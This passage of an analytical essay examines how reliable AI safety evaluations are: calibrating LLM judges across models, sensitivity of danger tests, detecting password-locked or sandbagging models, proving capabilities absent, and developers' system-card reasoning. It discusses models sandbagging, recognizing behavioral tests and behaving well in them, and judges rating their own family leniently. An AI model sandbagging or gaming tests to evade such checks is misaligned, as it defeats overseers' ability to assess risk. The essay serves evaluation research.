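Gemma 3 was better than Qwen at biology, but with shared calibration, both judges' results put it far behind. With Mistral as the judge, the 95% confidence interval ran from 19 to 49 points in Qwen's favor, so the result looked conclusive even though it favored the wrong model.

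The correction put Gemma 3's biology accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%. The main cause was that Mistral rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Mistral also accepted most of both models' wrong answers. If its error rates on Qwen applied to a model that was always wrong, it would accept about 60% of that model's answers. It accepted 70% of Gemma 3's, only slightly more, so the correction produced a low estimate.

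If the raw verdicts rank two models wrongly, applying the same calibration to both also can't correct the ranking. Subtracting one corrected estimate from the other cancels the shared false alarm rate and leaves the raw difference divided by J, so the correction only widens the estimated gap.

In math, where the models were practically tied, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The corrected comparisons still favored Qwen, and their confidence intervals excluded a tie. When two models are this close, small differences in error rates can produce a false winner.

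Model-specific calibration avoided the confident mistake in biology but did not give a good answer. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for Mistral's comparison ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. A different method, which estimates the judge's average error from labeled answers by each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

These were knowledge questions, not tests for danger, so we can infer little from the size of the differences about a monitor for sabotage or deception. But the results show that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between two models of similar ability. The error rates could differ more between a much more capable successor and its predecessors.

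### Evidence from safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to safety testing. It compares the verdicts of judges that decide whether a response is harmful with 6,642 human labels, and finds that the judges often do little better than chance. The kind of attack, the model under attack and the subject of the request all affected their accuracy. However, people labeled only responses that another judge had already called harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that a judge would easily get right, so accuracy on all responses was probably higher.

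Researchers can test the transport assumption directly on harmful content using the public dataset from *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 37,660 responses by four models to risky Chinese prompts, with reference labels and the verdicts of seven safety judges, which is enough to calculate each judge's J separately for each model. The paper reports that all seven judges caught fewer unsafe responses when the prompts used acrostics, in which certain characters spell out a hidden message. A judge could therefore be less sensitive on a model that is unusually easy to trick with acrostics.

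Landesberg and Narayan found that a calibration can carry over between closely related models. They calibrated a small OpenAI judge, GPT-4.1 nano, on answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then tested whether its corrected scores were right on average for four other configurations, treating GPT-5's scores as the truth. The calibration held for a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a configuration designed to give poor and confusing answers, overestimating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

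This is encouraging for routine comparisons of ordinary models. The failure matters more for safety testing, because the calibration overrated the only deliberately bad model. The three successes are also somewhat uncertain, since GPT-5 comes from the same company as the judge and may make some of the same mistakes.

### Judges from the same family

A judge may be more lenient toward models from its own company. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) used a Gemini model to judge how three models responded to harmful requests, then had GPT-4o check 150 of the responses. The Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. With about 50 responses per model, the difference for Gemini 3 Pro is about four responses.

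Other experiments also suggest that models judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate identical outputs as more correct and less harmful when the outputs appear to be their own. Landesberg and Narayan found that, even after calibration, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 6.5 percentage points compared with the results of automatic tests.

But judges are not always lenient toward models in their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B rejected about 25% of the correct answers from Gemma 3, an earlier model in its family, but only about 3% of those from Qwen. Mistral rejected the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers as Gemma 4 did. A developer therefore can't assume that a related judge is too lenient and adjust its scores downward.

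### Options for a new model

The most reliable option is to label some of the new model's own answers. Chen and colleagues describe a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which doesn't assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge flags 23.5% of a new model's answers, and experts label a random 400 of them. The experts find 20 bad answers (5%), while the judge flagged 94 (23.5%). The developer subtracts this overcount of 18.5 percentage points from the share the judge flagged among all the answers.

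When bad answers are this rare, the judge adds little to the experts' labels. The labels alone give a margin of error of about two points, while simple subtraction gives nearly four because the judge's many false alarms add noise. A refined version, which gives less weight to a poor judge, gives a slightly smaller margin than the labels alone. With the error rates in this example, the judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers help only about as much as 60 extra labels would.

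Fresh labels are also only as reliable as the reference standard used to assign them, which is a particular problem for deception. If the question is whether the model as a whole is dangerous, a reliable label for the new model would already answer it, so the test would be unnecessary.

Measuring the error rates separately for different kinds of answers takes less work. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method. Suppose a judge clears 95% of good short answers but only 70% of good long ones. If 80% of the old model's good answers were short, the judge's specificity was 0.90. If only 40% of the new model's good answers are short, specificity falls to 0.80, as in the earlier example. Correcting the results for short and long answers separately, then weighting them by the new model's shares of short and long answers, again gives the right figure of 5%.

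As with any stratified figures, this works only if the error rates within each group stay the same and the old model gave every kind of answer that the new one gives. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, accounting for length raised the share of model pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but did not make the estimates themselves more accurate.

A developer can also use a small number of labels to check whether the old error rates still apply. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, using the same calibration for both models is hard to defend.

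An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence that the old rates are safe to use. In the table of invented cases, a judge with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.80 has the same J as before, but the estimate is 17.5% instead of 5%. In Fiedler's test on engineering questions, Mistral's J did not differ significantly between Qwen and Gemma 3, yet shared calibration turned Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points into about 21. Mistral rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma 3's, and J partly hid this gap because the difference on correct answers went the other way. It is therefore better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

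Sensitivity is especially hard to check when misbehavior is rare. If 5% of a model's answers are bad, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten bad ones. If the judge catches nine of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%. But a fall in specificity from 90% to 80% would probably be noticeable, because the judge would flag about 38 of the roughly 190 good answers instead of 19.

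If new labels are unavailable, the developer can report a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose the judge flags 14% of the new model's answers, and its sensitivity could plausibly be between 0.50 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.80 and 0.95. The share of bad answers could then be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The upper end is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.45, which uses the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity.

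The ranges should be at least as wide as the differences researchers have already measured between models, and wider if the new model is unusual. Whether the result is useful depends on the rate of bad answers the developer can tolerate. If the limit is 25%, even the upper end of the result is acceptable, but if it is 1%, the judge's verdicts cannot show whether the model meets it.

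## What a clean result on a new model can show

After a test finds nothing dangerous in a new model, the developer usually wants to conclude that the model is safe enough to release. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The result was negative by a rule that the testers had fixed in advance.
2. If the model were dangerous, the test would probably have flagged it.
3. The model was unlikely enough to be dangerous in the first place that the remaining risk is acceptable.
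4. Nobody will get much more out of the released model than the testers got out of the one they tested.

### How far a negative result lowers the risk

Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test has a specificity of 0.90. If π is the chance before the test, the chance that remains after a negative result is

π(1 − Se) / [π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp]

| Sensitivity on the new model | Chance of danger after a negative result |
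|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2.4% |
| 0.50 | 5.8% |
| 0.10 | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so a negative result doesn't change the probability that the model is dangerous. Specificity matters much less than sensitivity. If specificity fell from 0.90 to 0.60, the probability in the first row would rise only from 0.6% to 0.9%. How reassuring a negative result is therefore depends mostly on sensitivity, which is also the figure least certain to carry over to a new model.

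An evaluator who is unsure about the sensitivity can average over its possible values. If there is a 90% chance that it is still 0.95 and a 10% chance that it has dropped to 0.50, the remaining risk is 1.2%, twice what it would be if the sensitivity were known to be 0.95.

Whether that is safe enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, the safeguards are worthwhile unless the chance of danger is below about 1%. If the chance was 10% before the test, the test would need a sensitivity of at least 0.92 on the new model for a clean result to justify leaving the safeguards off.

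### Too few cases, or the wrong kind

A measured sensitivity usually comes from very few cases, which is one reason to doubt it. If a test detects all n known cases, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/n), because a test with a lower sensitivity would detect all n less than 5% of the time.

| Known cases, all detected | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
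| 36 | 0.92 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for a lower bound of 0.95 on sensitivity from 59 to 93. Anthropic's large search found all four known break-ins again, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 0.47. This bound is optimistic because the formula assumes independent cases, and all four break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

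More cases of the same kind reduce this sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty about transfer. If a detector caught 1,000 out of 1,000 password-locked models, the lower bound on its detection rate for such models would be 0.997, but its detection rate would still be unknown for models that learned to underperform without being deliberately trained to.

A tester with 60 model organisms can therefore learn more about transfer by making them in six different ways than by making them all the same way. Detecting all ten organisms made by one method gives a lower bound of only 0.74 on the detection rate for that method, but the trial could reveal a method whose organisms the test misses. Consistent success across very different methods would be some evidence for the transport assumption, though a new model might still differ from all six kinds of organism.

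### When testers can call a capability absent

Capability testers face a similar sampling problem within a single model, since a model that fails 20 times might succeed on the next attempt. In the 2026 conference paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers choose a success rate p₀ that would be unacceptable and start by assuming the model's true rate is at least that high. They may call the capability absent at that level only if the model succeeds so rarely that this assumption becomes implausible.

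If the model never succeeds, the testers need enough attempts to make (1 − p₀)ⁿ no more than 0.05.

| Unacceptable success rate | Attempts needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the model succeeds once, the number of attempts required rises from 299 to 473. A test that allows no successes in 299 attempts also fails many acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 0.2%, well below a 1% limit, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

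Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, in which the testers weigh the evidence as it arrives and stop once it is decisive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. If the test compares success rates of 1% and 0.2%, for example, one success cancels the evidence from about 200 failures.

Testing ten capabilities at once raises the number of attempts needed from 299 to 528 under the Bonferroni correction. The correction makes it harder to establish that a capability is absent, because the burden of proof here is on the claim of safety. In the study of attack plans by Gupta and colleagues, it instead made danger harder to establish.

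Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. A model that fails all 20 attempts, for example, could still have a true success rate as high as 14%.

The guarantee from the 299 attempts covers only the success rate under the testers' own set-up, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. If a missing tool blocks the model, it will block all 299 attempts, which together then provide little more evidence than a single attempt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much the set-up matters. In the original version of a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited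 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Repeating the original test more often would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

The limit also has to account for repeated attempts. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can recognize a success and try again has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A guarantee for the tested tasks also may not extend to other tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks can certify a whole family of tasks. They show that, for tests across several environments, the amount of data required depends on a measure of how widely the environments differ.

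Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can put a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit. That is right if an upper limit means a guarantee, but a negative result still lowers the probability of danger whenever the test flags dangerous models more often than harmless ones. They also allow that, for misuse, evaluators only need to be reliably better than attackers at eliciting a model's abilities. A misaligned model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

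### The complaint about developers' reports

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that developers published strong scores and called their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that claim. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of them. It did not explain why it still judged o3 to fall short of the dangerous level, or what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Without a cut-off, readers cannot tell whether such results are positive or negative.

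Stein-Perlman also argued that companies were not eliciting their models' full capabilities. Anthropic scored 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks where METR had scored 0.51 with the same model, although Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one.

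By late 2026, at least some reports explained much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, as the ability to "functionally substitute" for the rare experts such a project would need. It also gives a cut-off for a notable result on each automated biology test.

| Test | Cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
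| Virology troubleshooting exam | expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences | top quarter of 57 human participants | passed |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | score of a specialized protein model | passed |

The last two tests concern novel weapons, and Mythos 5.1 passed both, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2. The company regards passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so a failure would have been reassuring, but the passes did not show that the model had reached that level. Anthropic therefore relied on human experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Reviewers also found that the model rarely had new ideas, presented overoptimistic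 plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings, and Anthropic considered such weaknesses "disqualifying".

This argument is fairly good, since a model with these weaknesses is a poor replacement for a rare expert. But Anthropic did not state what ratings would have reversed the verdict, and some of the evidence conflicted with it. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably distinguish the work of generalist biologists from that of specialists when both used the model. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in that scenario. Many of the experts also worked with an earlier version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were more pronounced than the final model's. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence.

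A mistaken verdict on one model can lead to mistaken verdicts on later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 partly because it shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged partly by comparing it with Mythos 5. Anthropic had called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The comparisons save work, but if Mythos 5 was a false negative, the two later models may be as well.

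A numerical threshold makes a verdict easier to dispute. Anthropic treats a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress as one sign that AI has begun to automate AI research. Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold, noting that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, potentially up to three. An estimate this close to the cut-off is better described as inconclusive than as negative.

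### Safety margins

Developers sometimes take precautions before a danger is proven. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, although it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It also applied expanded biology safeguards to the model despite the negative verdict on CB-2. OpenAI acted on Astra's cyber abilities when it could not rule out the Critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels to its framework. These precautions make a false negative less harmful because some protection is already in place.

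A margin can also make a false negative less likely. Suppose a score of 70 marks the dangerous level, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. A cut-off of 70 would miss half of the models exactly at that level, while a cut-off of 50 would miss only 2%. But if poor elicitation or sandbagging lowered those models' scores by 30 points, even the cut-off of 50 would miss 84% of them.

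Such margins shrink as models improve. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the argument that a model is incapable of causing harm can be strong when the margin is large, but is likely to work poorly for very capable systems. METR (2026), for example, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this view on the mistakes it had seen the model make, the general trend in capabilities and some information from Anthropic.

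### When a second test helps

Developers often rely on several lines of evidence, which is sensible if each can catch what the others miss. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and an evaluator clears it only if two tests are both negative. Each test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and their false alarms are independent.

| Tests | Combined sensitivity | Chance of danger after all negative results |
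|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| Two tests, independent misses | 0.91 | 1.2% |
| Two tests, misses correlated at 0.5 | 0.81 | 2.6% |
| Two tests, identical misses | 0.70 | 4.0% |

Using two tests lowers specificity to 0.81 in every case, so the developer gets more false alarms even if the second test catches nothing new. In the last row, the second negative result slightly raises the probability that the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model that passed the first test is certain to pass the second, while a harmless one has a 10% chance of a false alarm.

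Tests that fail for the same reason tend to miss the same models. If 40% of dangerous models recognize every behavioral test and behave well in it, and each test catches 90% of the remaining dangerous models, one test has a sensitivity of 0.54 and two together have 0.59. Adding more such tests cannot raise the sensitivity above 0.60. A method that does not depend on the model's behavior in a test, such as checking real use or examining its training data, has a better chance of finding the models these tests miss.

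Outside reviewers may not provide independent evidence either. Anthropic reported that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 agreed with its own view of the model's research abilities. But METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR can still catch faulty reasoning this way, but if Anthropic's tests had underestimated the model, much of METR's evidence would have had the same error.

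Anthropic's argument in its August risk report has a similar structure. The company concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims that it is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent. But if the company judged its earlier models by audits like the current one, a blind spot in those audits would weaken both the argument from past experience and the one from the new assessment.

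### What an evaluation report should state

Medical researchers have standards for reporting this kind of information. STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and QUADAS-2 helps reviewers judge how far such a study might be biased and whether it applies to their own patients. QUADAS-2 covers the selection of patients, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. STARD-AI and QUADAS-AI adapt the two for medical tests that use AI. They were designed for AI as the diagnostic tool, not as the patient, but most of their concerns also apply to evaluations of AI models. A report on such an evaluation should state:

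1. the target condition, including the level of ability or rate of misconduct that counts as dangerous;
2. the version of the model tested and any differences from the released one;
3. the tools, time, attempts and extra training used for elicitation, with evidence that these were adequate;
4. the cut-off, when the testers set it, and how they treat inconclusive results;
5. the number and kinds of known cases and non-cases, with sensitivity, specificity and margins of error for each kind;
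6. the reference standard, and whether the people applying it knew the test result;
7. which cases received a full check and how the testers chose them;
8. the reasons for expecting the error rates to hold on this model, including any signs that it recognized the test;
9. the rule for combining results, and what would have reversed the verdict.

The Mythos 5.1 card covers the first two items well and much of the third. It gives cut-offs for the automated biology tests, but no error rates and no rule for weighing the tests against the experts' judgment. It also shows why inconclusive results need a rule. A version of the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. The same result would have counted as positive under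 the rule OpenAI applied to Astra.

Tests also change after publication. OpenAI later updated some of the alignment evaluations in its report on GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions. This is good practice because error rates measured on the old version of a test may not apply to the new one.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of a biology test could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. They could show those details to a regulator or outside reviewer and still publish the cut-offs, the numbers of cases and the error rates. For the test at the start of this section, a developer might report publicly that a negative result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to between 0.6% and 5.8%, depending on whether sensitivity on the new model is closer to 0.95 or 0.50.
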